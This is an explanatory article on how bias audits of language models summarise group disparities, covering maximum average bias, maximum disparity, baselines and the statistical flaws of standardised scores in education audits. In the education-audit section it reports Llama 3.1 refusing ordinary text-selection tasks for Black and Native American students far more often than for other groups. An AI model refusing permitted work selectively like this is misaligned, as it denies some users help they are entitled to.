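# Measuring group disparities in language model bias audits: maximum average bias, maximum disparity and their statistical limits

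## What a bias audit across many groups measures

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model treats people differently because of traits such as race or religion. The auditor takes a case that calls for a judgement, such as a job application, a loan request or a student's file, and sends it to the model many times, changing only a demographic cue between versions. The cue may be a name that most readers associate with one race, or a statement that the applicant is Hindu. The auditor then compares the responses. If the model approves the application less often for a Hindu applicant than for a Christian one, qualifications cannot explain the gap, because they are the same in both versions.

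A bias audit of two groups produces a single gap. Some audits now cover a dozen or more groups, and auditors may summarize all the comparisons in one or two figures. One is the maximum average bias, the largest deviation of any group from a baseline. Another is the maximum disparity, the gap between the highest and lowest groups.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious written applications to real decision-makers and vary only the details that suggest the applicant's race, sex or other characteristic. Researchers in Britain were running such studies by 1970. In the best-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented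 résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names.

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews instead. But no two actors match in every respect an employer might notice, the actors know what the study is looking for, and the cost keeps samples small. Résumés avoid these problems because the same résumé can carry either name. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their method has drawbacks too, since it measures callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not have inferred race from the names. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger experiment, with over 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. Distinctively Black names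 lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The applications also varied signals of sex, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and political leaning, so the experiment tested several kinds of discrimination at once.

The design carries over to language models almost unchanged and costs far less to run. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and for most of them the gap was in the opposite direction, by up to 3.01 points.

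Some bias audits instead compare how often a tool selects people from each group. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish these rates by race and gender, relative to the group selected most often. The rates depend on both how the tool treats a group and how qualified that group's applicants are. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues faced this problem in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, which used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. GPT-3.5's ratings differed somewhat between groups, but the ratings alone could not show why. So they rewrote every application eight times, once for each combination of four races and two genders, and asked eight models to rate the results from 1 to 5. Most models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than otherwise identical men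 and White applicants.

A correspondence experiment measures only the effect of the cue. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted names before reading an application would pass a name-based audit perfectly. It could still penalise a group through other details. They found that models can often guess race and gender from applications without names or pronouns.

### One early audit, from prompt to estimate

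*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) extended the method well beyond hiring. The researchers, all at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to test its Claude 2.0 model on decisions that nobody had yet given to a model. They had a language model list 96 decision topics and write a template for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. Each template had to end in a yes/no question where "yes" was the good outcome for the person. After a manual review, they kept 70, ranging from parole and organ transplants to merchandise returns.

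Filling the blanks with 9 ages, 3 genders and 5 races gave 135 profiles per template and 9,450 prompts in total. In one prompt, the question is whether a firm should make an offer to a 30-year-old white female accountant with stellar credentials but little experience. In a second version of the audit, a name and pronouns replaced the stated race and gender.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, rather than a single yes or no answer. They rescaled it so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" summed to one, then took the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are useful near the extremes because they have no upper or lower limit. If the model already gives "yes" a probability of 95%, a preference for some group can raise that by at most five percentage points. A shift of +1.0 in log-odds takes a probability of 50% to about 73%.

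Finally, the audit compared each group with a reference person, a white man aged 60. The main analysis used a regression that allowed each demographic effect to vary from template to template, but a simpler calculation gave nearly the same answer. For each of the 70 templates, it subtracts the average log-odds for the reference group from the average for another group, such as Black applicants. The mean of these differences estimates how much the model favours or disfavours the group, and their spread shows how far chance could have moved that mean. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when only a name indicated the attribute. The audit did not cover religion, and it estimated the effect of each attribute separately, not of combinations such as race and gender.

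Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, later found faults in the published prompts and discarded five of the 70 scenarios. In two of the five, "yes" was the bad outcome. One of these asked whether to suspend a person's account permanently. They also found that the wording changed along with the demographic label, because a language model had filled in the blanks and smoothed the grammar. They rebuilt the other 65 scenarios so that only the demographic cue and the grammar that depends on it changed, and still found systematic differences by race and gender in the two newer models they tested.

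Even in a clean template, changing a demographic cue means changing words, and the new wording may itself affect the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) reran the original scenarios on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. On the larger one, replacing "white" with "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, a big effect. But they also paraphrased each scenario, changing about as many words but no demographics, and none of their 14 demographic changes moved the answers detectably more than the matching paraphrase did. They note that this does not contradict the Claude 2.0 result, which concerned a different model. These tests also measured how far answers moved, regardless of direction. If paraphrases push some answers up and others down, their effects would largely cancel in an average, while the effect of a cue that pushes steadily one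 way would not. The finding is therefore a strong reason to distrust counts of changed answers, but a weaker reason to distrust differences between averages.

### Groups, outcomes and baselines

An attribute is a demographic dimension that the audit varies, such as religion. A group is one value of an attribute, such as Hindu, and an intersectional group combines values of several attributes, such as Black women. The outcome is whatever the auditor records from each response: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a log-odds. (The form of the question can matter as much as the cue. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran found that the choice between rating and ranking applicants had effects rivalling those of the names.)

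A run is one complete set of responses to the same prompts from the same model. A group mean is the average outcome for one group over all prompts and runs. If a yes/no decision is scored as 1 or 0, the group mean is the approval rate.

An auditor needs a baseline to judge whether a group does well or badly. The baseline can be the mean over all groups, the mean for a reference group such as 60-year-old white men, or the mean for a prompt with no demographic cue. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) used the third in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They asked six models for advice about students from 14 groups, and subtracted the mean rating for an otherwise identical "student" with no label from each group's mean rating.

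The choice of baseline can change the finding. When the case notes described the student in vague, negative terms, nearly every group in that study scored above the unlabelled student. An auditor who used the mean over groups as the baseline would have missed this, because an increase shared by all groups also raises the mean. An unlabelled prompt is an imperfect baseline too, because the model's output may still reflect assumptions about a person whose race or class isn't mentioned.

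### How the comparisons multiply

Each new attribute adds its groups to the total. The number of pairs grows faster, because an attribute with K groups has K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The number of full combinations, with one group from each attribute, grows faster still, because the group counts multiply. The table starts with gender alone and adds one attribute at a time.

| Attributes varied | Groups | Pairs within an attribute | Full combinations | Pairs of combinations |
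|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| and race (5) | 7 | 11 | 10 | 45 |
| and religion (10) | 17 | 56 | 100 | 4,950 |
| and age (9) | 26 | 92 | 900 | 404,550 |

Testing each group in several situations multiplies the number of comparisons again. Adamczyk and colleagues compared 14 groups with the baseline in 6 counselling contexts and at 9 levels of detail about the student, which makes 756 comparisons, not counting any between one group and another.

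Nobody can take in that many numbers by eye. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) describes a developer who wants to know which candidate model has the smallest disparities by age, or whether a given model differs more by age or by language. The developer can't tell either from a bar chart with dozens of bars per model, and with hundreds of candidates the charts are useless. Auditors therefore use a summary metric, a formula that turns many group means into one number, which Lum and colleagues call a "meta-metric". The maximum average bias and the maximum disparity are both summary metrics.

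### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented audit in which a model decides whether to approve a loan application. The auditor varies gender (2 groups), race (5) and religion (10), one attribute at a time, and collects 200 independent responses for each of the 17 groups, 3,400 in all. The model's true approval rate is 50% for every group, so it has no demographic bias.

The auditor will not see 50% in every row, just as 200 tosses of a fair coin do not always give 100 heads. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error in a group mean. For an approval rate p and n independent responses, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Approval rates of 47% or 53% would be common, and roughly one group in twenty would be more than 7 points from 50%. The gap between two groups includes the chance error of both, so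 its standard error is larger, about 5 points.

Real audits reuse prompts, so their responses are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs of candidates for each job posting, and Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application. If an application is strong, the model will probably approve most of its versions, so the eighth version adds less information than a new application would. A formula that treats every response as independent can therefore understate the uncertainty in a group mean. Reuse can help when measuring a gap between two groups, because the strength of a shared application cancels when the auditor subtracts one mean from the other. Both teams treated all responses from one posting, or one original application, as a cluster. This adjustment changed none of Gao and colleagues' main conclusions, but other auditors would need to make it to know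 whether it changes theirs.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Lum and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded term, and this subject uses it in two senses. A model has demographic bias when its true group means differ. Estimation bias is the expected difference between a formula's estimate and the true value, or the average error over many repetitions of the whole audit.

Demographic bias and estimation bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a model approves women 4 points more often than men. The observed gap, one mean minus the other, will be too large in some audits and too small in others, but it will average 4 points over many audits. The model has demographic bias, but the formula has no estimation bias. In the running example, the model treats everyone alike. If the auditor reports the absolute gap between men and women, the figure can't fall below zero, and chance will almost always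 put it above zero, so the formula has estimation bias even though the model has no demographic bias. Lum and colleagues found estimation bias in every summary metric they identified in published fairness research and open-source auditing tools, and the bias exaggerated disparities.

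## How maximum average bias, maximum disparity and similar summaries are calculated

Every summary metric starts from the group means m₁, m₂, …, m_K for the K groups of one attribute. Subtracting the baseline b from each group mean gives the average biases, which are positive for groups that do better than the baseline and negative for groups that do worse. The metrics differ in how they reduce the group means to one number.

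Suppose two models decide on loan applications from members of five religions. Model A approves 52% of applications from four of the groups and 42% from the fifth. Model B approves 55% from two groups, 50% from one and 45% from the other two. These are true rates, with no chance error. Both models have a mean approval rate of 50% across the groups. With that mean as the baseline, the average biases are +2, +2, +2, +2 and −8 points for model A, and +5, +5, 0, −5 and −5 points for model B.

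| Summary metric | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum average bias | max abs(mₖ − b) | 8 points | 5 points |
| Maximum disparity | max mₖ − min mₖ | 10 points | 10 points |
| Highest-to-lowest ratio | max mₖ / min mₖ | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Mean absolute bias | (1/K) Σ abs(mₖ − b) | 3.2 points | 4 points |
| Variance between groups | Σ (mₖ − mean)² / (K − 1) | 20 | 25 |
| Share of groups more than 4 points from the baseline | (number of such groups) / K | 20% | 80% |

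The models tie on maximum disparity because both have a 10-point gap between their highest and lowest groups. Model A is worse on maximum average bias because one of its groups is 8 points below the mean, while no group in model B is more than 5 points from the mean. Model B is worse on mean absolute bias because four of its five groups are well away from the mean. An auditor could therefore justify recommending either model by choosing the metric.

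The variance squares each deviation, so large deviations count for more than they do in the mean absolute bias. It is measured in squared percentage points, so most readers will find its square root, the standard deviation, easier to picture. The standard deviation is about 4.5 points for model A and 5 for model B. Lum and colleagues found no paper or auditing tool that summarised disparities with the variance, but they added it to their comparison because they could work out its estimation bias exactly.

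The share of groups beyond a threshold depends heavily on the threshold. With a limit of 4 points, model B's share is four times model A's. With a limit of 6 points, model B has no groups beyond it and model A still has one. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, use a metric of this type, the share of groups for which a model's rate of toxic or disparaging text exceeds an acceptable level. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead reports the share of pairwise comparisons that are statistically significant. That share depends on the sample size as well as the size of the gaps. If the gaps are real, collecting more responses will make more of them significant, and the model will look more biased even though it hasn't changed.

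The ratio is the only metric in the table that depends on the overall approval rate. If both models approved 40 points fewer applications from every group, their maximum disparities would stay at 10 points, but the ratio would rise to 6 for model A (12% against 2%) and to 3 for model B (15% against 5%). The ratio also changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of approvals. Model A rejects 58% of one group and 48% of the others, a ratio of 1.21, while model B's rejection rates of 55% and 45% give 1.22. By this metric, model A is slightly worse on approvals, but model B is slightly worse on rejections.

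*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), a study of fairness in audio models, reports both the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest word error rates across accent groups, before and after a repair to a speech model. Before the repair, the rates ranged from 16.1% to 28.7%, a gap of 12.6 points and a ratio of 1.78. Afterwards they ranged from 14.9% to 23.5%, a gap of 8.6 points and a ratio of 1.58. If the ratios had been calculated from accuracy (100% minus the error rate), they would have been only 1.18 before and 1.11 after. Employment regulators also use ratios, so an auditor may have to report one, but a ratio means little without the two rates it was calculated from.

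Names for these quantities vary between papers. "Maximum average bias" is a descriptive name, not an established term, and Lum and colleagues call the same quantity the "max absolute difference". They call the maximum disparity the "max-min difference", while *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which tested for bias in the decisions of AI agents, calls it the "demographic parity difference". The abbreviation MAB can be misread as maximum average bias, but the audits that define it use it for the mean absolute bias. Confusing the two would mean reporting model A's maximum average bias as 3.2 points instead of 8.

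In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) fitted a wide range of published metrics with different names into three general forms. These compare groups in pairs, compare each group with a background value, or compare all the groups at once.

### How far the two maxima can differ

With the mean over groups as the baseline, the maximum average bias M can't stray far from the maximum disparity D:

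D/2 ≤ M ≤ D(K − 1)/K

To prove this, let u be the highest group's distance above the mean, and v the lowest group's distance below it. Then D = u + v, and M is the larger of u and v. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so M is at least D/2.

For the upper limit, suppose u is the larger distance, so that M = u. Deviations from a mean add up to zero. The highest group's deviation is +u, so the other K − 1 deviations add up to −u and average −u/(K − 1). The lowest deviation can't be above that average, so v is at least u/(K − 1). D = u + v is therefore at least u + u/(K − 1), which equals uK/(K − 1). Rearranging gives M ≤ D(K − 1)/K. If v is the larger distance, the same argument applies with the highest and lowest groups swapped.

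Model B is at the lower limit because its highest and lowest groups are equally far from the mean, so M = 10/2 = 5. Model A is at the upper limit because all but one of its groups are tied, so M = 10 × 4/5 = 8. With ten groups, M can be anywhere from 50% to 90% of D.

With two groups the limits are equal and M is always half of D, so reporting both for men and women gives no more information than reporting one. The limits also imply that if one model's maximum disparity is at least twice another's for the same groups, its maximum average bias is larger too, so both metrics rank the two models in the same order. With this baseline, maximum average bias can't exceed maximum disparity, so a result where it does must contain a mistake.

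### What the baseline changes

The maximum disparity can be calculated without a baseline, because subtracting the same number from every group's value does not change the gaps between groups. The choice of baseline can greatly change the maximum average bias and the mean absolute bias, which both require one.

If the auditor uses one of model A's four favoured groups as the reference, the average biases are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10 points, so the maximum average bias is 10 and the mean absolute bias is 2. If the auditor uses the disfavoured group instead, the average biases are 0, +10, +10, +10 and +10. The maximum average bias is still 10, but the mean absolute bias rises to 8, even though the model has not changed. When the reference is one of the groups, it always lies somewhere between the lowest and highest groups, so the maximum average bias is between D/2 and D.

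That limit doesn't apply when bias is measured against a prompt with no demographic cue, because all the groups can be on the same side of it. If model B approved 40% of applicants whose religion the prompt didn't mention, its average biases would be +15, +15, +10, +5 and +5. The maximum average bias would be 15 points, larger than the maximum disparity of 10. Adamczyk and colleagues found this kind of shift with vague, negative case notes.

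The auditor can also compare each group with a baseline that includes only the other groups. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports the most deviant group's gap from the others alongside the demographic parity difference. If "the others" means their average, each deviation is K/(K − 1) times as large as a deviation from the overall mean, because the group no longer pulls the baseline towards itself. Model A's worst group is 8 points below the mean of all five groups but 10 points below the mean of the other four.

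Some papers in Lum and colleagues' survey also adjust the largest deviation for the size of the group. One way is to multiply each deviation by the group's share of the population. A 10-point deviation for a group that makes up 1% of people would then count the same as a 0.2-point deviation for a group that makes up half. This weighting may suit an estimate of total harm, but it makes it very hard for a small group to have the largest deviation after weighting.

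### Keeping or dropping the sign

The mean absolute bias has to drop the signs because average biases measured from their own mean always sum to zero. The maximum average bias doesn't need to drop the sign, and dropping it loses information. A mirror image of model A would approve four groups at 48% and one at 58%. It would have the same maximum average bias, maximum disparity, mean absolute bias and variance as model A, even though model A approves one group less often than the rest and the mirror image approves one group more often. The auditor can easily fix this by printing the group's name and the sign with the number, as in "−8 points, Hindu" instead of "8 points".

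When the auditor averages over prompts, differences with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a model approves Hindu applicants 10 percentage points more often than Christian applicants for car loans, and 10 points less often for mortgages. If the audit contains equal numbers of car loan and mortgage prompts, both groups have the same mean approval rate and the maximum disparity is zero. If the auditor instead calculates the disparity for each kind of loan and then averages the two, the average disparity is 10 points.

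The average of the largest gaps on each prompt is always at least as large as the largest average gap between any two groups. On any one prompt, the gap between two particular groups is at most the largest gap on that prompt, so their average gap is at most the average of the largest gaps. This holds for every pair, including the pair with the largest average gap.

The right order depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a group is disadvantaged overall should average first. Taking the maximum on each prompt first is better for finding out whether religion affects individual decisions, since favourable decisions on car loans do not help an applicant who is refused a mortgage. However, each per-prompt figure is based on fewer responses, so chance inflates it more.

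Published scores use both orders, and it isn't always obvious which. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* calculates the demographic parity difference within each scenario. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* illustrates its cases with 20 agents per group, so a single agent's choice moves a group's rate by 5 points. The "Stereotype Bias" score in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* is also a mean of maxima. It averages the largest Jensen–Shannon divergences (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) found for gender, ethnicity and age.

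Taking absolute values before averaging has a similar effect, because differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) averaged absolute differences over scenarios, languages and attributes for eleven models, and the highest score was 8.1 times the lowest. The paper warns against using that overall score alone. Even Llama-4-Maverick, the only model with low scores on all three attributes, scored 0.050 for religious appearance, 0.043 for gender and 0.007 for race.

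An audit that measures several outcomes can also average across them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' explanations on eight measures, such as lexical complexity. For each attribute, it reports the average Cohen's d, which is the gap between two means divided by the spread of individual scores. It also counts the measures on which each attribute had the largest gap. Religion has the highest average, 0.82, but a count of zero. An average and a count of worst cases can rank attributes differently, but these figures are inconsistent unless the count left religion out. The only two effects above 1.0 in the study are both for religion, so it must have had the largest gap on at least those two measures. The religion results also rest on just eight templates. Readers can catch such inconsistencies only if the paper prints the separate results as well as the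 summaries.

### The education audits

Two audits of language models as tutors report a Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) and a Maximum Difference Bias (MDB). Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) introduced both scores in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*. They tested nine models, three of them in depth: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Each prompt described the student with one of 27 characteristics, such as "low-income" or "neurodivergent". These characteristics belong to six attributes: race or ethnicity, sex or gender, disability, religion, national origin and income.

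The models did two tasks. In the ranking task, the model was given explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty, in random order, and picked one to suit the student. The group mean is the average level it picked. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers used three readability formulas to estimate the text's US school grade. The group mean is the average grade.

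Weissburg and colleagues found significant differences between groups within all six attributes. Income had the highest MAB, and income and disability had the highest MDB. Sex or gender and race or ethnicity had the lowest scores on both. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for "male" students than for "female" ones, and for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but both patterns reversed in the explanations it wrote itself. MAB and MDB can't show this reversal because they don't keep the sign of the differences.

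The choice of outcome hid a larger disparity in refusals. In the ranking task, Llama 3.1 refused to choose any text in more than 90% of prompts about Black and Native American students, and in fewer than 20% for every other group. The researchers noted this and removed the refusals from the data. If they had treated refusal as the outcome, the maximum disparity for race would have been more than 70 percentage points, even though race came out among the least biased attributes.

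The scores have a more basic problem. Before calculating them, Weissburg and colleagues standardise each group mean within its attribute:

Zₖ = (mₖ − mean of the group means) / (standard deviation of the group means)

MAB is the average of abs(Zₖ), and MDB is the highest Zₖ minus the lowest. Zₖ is divided by the standard deviation of the group means to make tasks with different scales, such as difficulty levels and school grades, comparable. But that standard deviation is itself a measure of disparity, so dividing by it removes the size of the gaps, which a bias score is supposed to measure.

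Two groups make this plain. If their means differ by g, each is g/2 from the average, and the standard deviation is also g/2. The standardised means are therefore +1 and −1, so MAB is 1 and MDB is 2. It makes no difference whether g is five school grades or a hundredth of one. (Software that divides by K − 1 in the standard deviation gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead, which are just as fixed.)

With more than two groups, the scores can vary, but they depend only on the relative spacing of the group means. For three groups, MAB must lie between 0.82 and 0.94, and MDB between 2.12 and 2.45. Model A, with five groups, has an MAB of 0.8 and an MDB of 2.5, and a model with the same relative spacing but gaps a tenth as large would have the same scores. The highest possible MDB is √(2K), where K is the number of groups, so it rises from 2 for two groups to 3.16 for five and 4 for eight.

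The ranking of attributes in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* therefore shows that the group means for income form a different pattern from those for race, possibly with a different number of groups, and not that income produces larger gaps. The paper marks lower scores as better in its plots, but no reduction in the gaps could bring these scores near zero. The significance tests don't depend on the two scores. To recover the real sizes of the gaps, readers need the means and standard deviations for each attribute, which are listed in an appendix.

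Auditors can put outcomes on a common scale without this fault by dividing the gap between groups by the spread of individual responses, which doesn't shrink along with the gap. Cohen's d does this. So does the "Z Score Difference" in Holistic AI's software library, which divides the difference in average scores by the pooled standard deviation. The library treats values from −0.1 to 0.1 as acceptable.

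In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) used the same two scores and extended the audit to combinations of attributes. They wrote profiles of science and engineering students in India and the United States. An Indian profile combines eight attributes, including caste, income, type of college and whether the student's schooling was in English. They sampled 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles and 100 of the 4,860 possible American ones. Four models then chose or wrote explanations of mathematics and science problems for each student.

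All four models gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones. Caste and race had no significant effect in most conditions. The gap grew when disadvantages were combined, reaching 2.55 school grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know which level of complexity is best for learning, so their results measure differences in treatment rather than harm.

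The paper defines the scores in two incompatible ways. The methods section gives the standardised formulas, while an appendix describes MAB as the largest difference between groups and MDB as the largest deviation from the overall mean. The results table lists a "Max MAB" and a "Max MDB" for each attribute. The two columns have the same absolute values, but only the MDB column keeps the sign.

For example, on questions from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.33 for able-bodied American students and 10.57 for disabled students, a gap of 0.76 grades. The table gives 0.38 for MAB and −0.38 for MDB, where the standardised formulas would have given 1 and 2. Both columns therefore hold the maximum average bias in school grades, and a reader who took MDB as the gap between groups would see only half the actual gap.

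When there are more than two groups, the bounds give a range for the gap. The table's largest entry is +1.07 grades, for Ivy League students with the model Qwen 2.5. The audit has five types of American college, with 20 profiles each, so the gap between the highest and lowest types must be between 1.34 and 2.14 grades.

Gupta and colleagues also report that their scores for single attributes match those of Weissburg and colleagues, and take this as a successful replication. If those scores are standardised, the match is weak evidence, because any two audits would agree perfectly on an attribute with two groups.

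### What laboratories publish

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's main public study of demographic bias, uses none of these formulas. It tested whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently according to their names, which ChatGPT can store between conversations. The researchers generated replies to 1.1 million real opening messages as if the user had, for example, a female-sounding or a male-sounding name. GPT-4o then compared each pair of replies without being told which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom.

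The score is a net rate, with the sign kept:

net rate = (share of pairs that match the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it)

Subtracting the reversed pairs corrects for differences that arise by chance. In the study's example, a user asks for "ece" project ideas, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of the pairs, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will happen in another quarter, so the net rate is zero. In the GPT-4o-mini results, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones across tasks, so the subtraction removed only a small part of the total.

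For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for all six models. The researchers also reported rates for 66 separate tasks, and these were higher. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, at least 20 times its overall rate. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. A single average over all chats would have hidden the story result, because a name makes no difference to many requests.

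For race, the study compared Asian, Black and Hispanic names with White ones, which covers three of the six possible pairs. The other three can't be calculated by subtraction, because each score is a judgement about a pair of replies, not a difference between two group means. This means a maximum disparity by race can't be calculated from the study's results. Taking the largest of the three rates would also be risky, because the model's judgements matched human ratings well for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well for the Black–White comparison (0.67) and the Hispanic–White one (only 0.34).

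Anthropic's recent publications focus more on political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models on whether they treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality. It doesn't compare demographic groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, summarizes the bias and integrity results in words, reporting that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones.

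Another system card from Anthropic lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Only BBQ is about demographic groups. Its questions are about two people from different groups, and some don't give enough information to answer. The benchmark tests whether the model's answers rely on stereotypes. It doesn't test how the model treats people, so a model could answer every question correctly and still approve fewer loans for applicants of one religion than another.

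## Whether to report the worst group or the average

Model A approves people of one religion far less often than people of the other four, while model B approves people of two religions somewhat less often than people of the other three. Which model is worse depends on the summary metric, so an auditor who can report only one metric needs a reason for choosing it.

### The argument for the maximum

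The argument for reporting a maximum has three steps:

1. Unequal treatment harms the members of particular groups. A Hindu applicant whom the model wrongly refuses gains nothing from its fair treatment of everyone else.
2. An average over groups can be small even when one group is far behind, because the many small deviations dilute the large one.
3. An auditor looking for harm should therefore report the worst gap.

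Arithmetic supports the claim about averages. Suppose a model approves K − 1 groups at the same rate and one group D points less often. The mean over groups is D/K points below the favoured groups' rate, so each favoured group has an average bias of +D/K and the disfavoured group has an average bias of −D(K − 1)/K. The absolute values add up to 2D(K − 1)/K, so the mean absolute bias is 2D(K − 1)/K². The standard deviation is D/√K. The table gives the results for a gap of 20 points.

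| Groups (K) | Mean absolute bias | Standard deviation | Maximum average bias | Maximum disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 19.6 | 20 |

With 50 groups, the mean absolute bias is below one point, although the model still approves one group 20 points less often than the rest. The standard deviation falls more slowly as groups are added, because squaring gives the large gap more weight. Czarnowska and colleagues saw averaging hide a gap in a model that picks out place names in text. They sorted countries into six groups by GDP and found a big difference in performance between the richest countries and poorer ones. Metrics that average over groups understated this difference.

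### Objections to the maximum

Harm falls on particular groups, but reporting only the worst-off group can hide harm to others. Suppose one model has an approval rate of 50% for nine religions and 40% for one, while another has a rate of 50% for five and 40% for five. Both have a maximum disparity of 10 points, even though the second model disadvantages five times as many groups. The maximum average bias is lower for the second model, at 5 points against 9, because the five disadvantaged groups bring the mean closer to their own rate.

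A maximum can also fail to reflect an improvement. If the developer of the second model raised four of the five disadvantaged groups to 50%, its results would be identical to the first model's. The maximum disparity would not change, and the maximum average bias would rise from 5 points to 9.

One argument for reporting the maximum is that the worst-off group ought to come first. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes a worst-case measure in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. But Rawls was concerned with how well the worst-off group does, not with how far it is below the best-off group. A model that cut every religion's approval rate to 40% would have no disparity, but no disadvantaged applicant would be better off. An auditor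 who applies Rawls's principle should therefore report the lowest group mean as well as the gap.

Taking one maximum across all attributes also treats a one-point difference as equally serious for religion, age and gender. People may reasonably disagree with that, and sometimes the scores don't measure the same thing. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, the gender score compares a woman with a man, while the scores for religious appearance and race compare a person who has the cue with one who has no cue. Reporting a separate maximum for each attribute avoids ranking these scores against each other.

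The maximum also depends on the noisiest part of the data, because chance has often made the most extreme group's mean look more extreme than it is.

Printing the full table of group means beside the maximum addresses most of these objections. Readers can see how many groups fare worse than others, notice when some of them improve, and decide for themselves which gaps matter most. In the running example, the table would have only 17 rows. The table doesn't remove the chance error from the maximum, though.

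### Splitting and combining groups

The maximum disparity also depends on how finely the auditor divides people. A group's mean always lies between the means of its parts, so splitting a group can only raise the maximum disparity or leave it unchanged. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should not depend on the number of groups, because otherwise nobody can compare attributes fairly. They criticise two influential metrics for summing the gaps for all groups without dividing by the number of groups. The maximum disparity has a similar fault, although it is not a sum.

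Ghosh and colleagues give the best reason to split groups anyway. In their example, equal numbers of Black and white people pass a selection, as do equal numbers of men and women, but everyone who passes is either a Black man or a white woman. An audit of race alone or gender alone would find no gap, while an audit of the four combinations would find the largest gap possible. Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering".

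Their measure, the min-max ratio, divides the lowest subgroup's value by the highest subgroup's, so 1 means equality. They applied it to a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They compared false negative rates, the share of candidates who passed but whom the model had predicted would fail. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, and 1.0% for white candidates and 2.6% for nonwhite candidates. Across eight combinations of race and gender, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men. The largest gap was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for gender alone and 1.6 for race alone. Black women had a higher rate than white men (3.9% against 1.5%), although women as a whole had a lower rate than men.

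Part of that increase comes from dividing race into finer groups. The audit of race alone put every nonwhite candidate in one group, while the combined audit separated Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates. The rate for Black candidates of both genders combined must lie between 3.9% and 6.5%, so an audit of race alone with finer groups would have found a larger gap.

The min-max ratio for the eight combinations is 0.037, which looks very bad. The ratio would be 0.94 (93.5% against 99.8%) if it were computed from the share of successful candidates whom the model identified correctly, while the gap would still be 6.3 percentage points.

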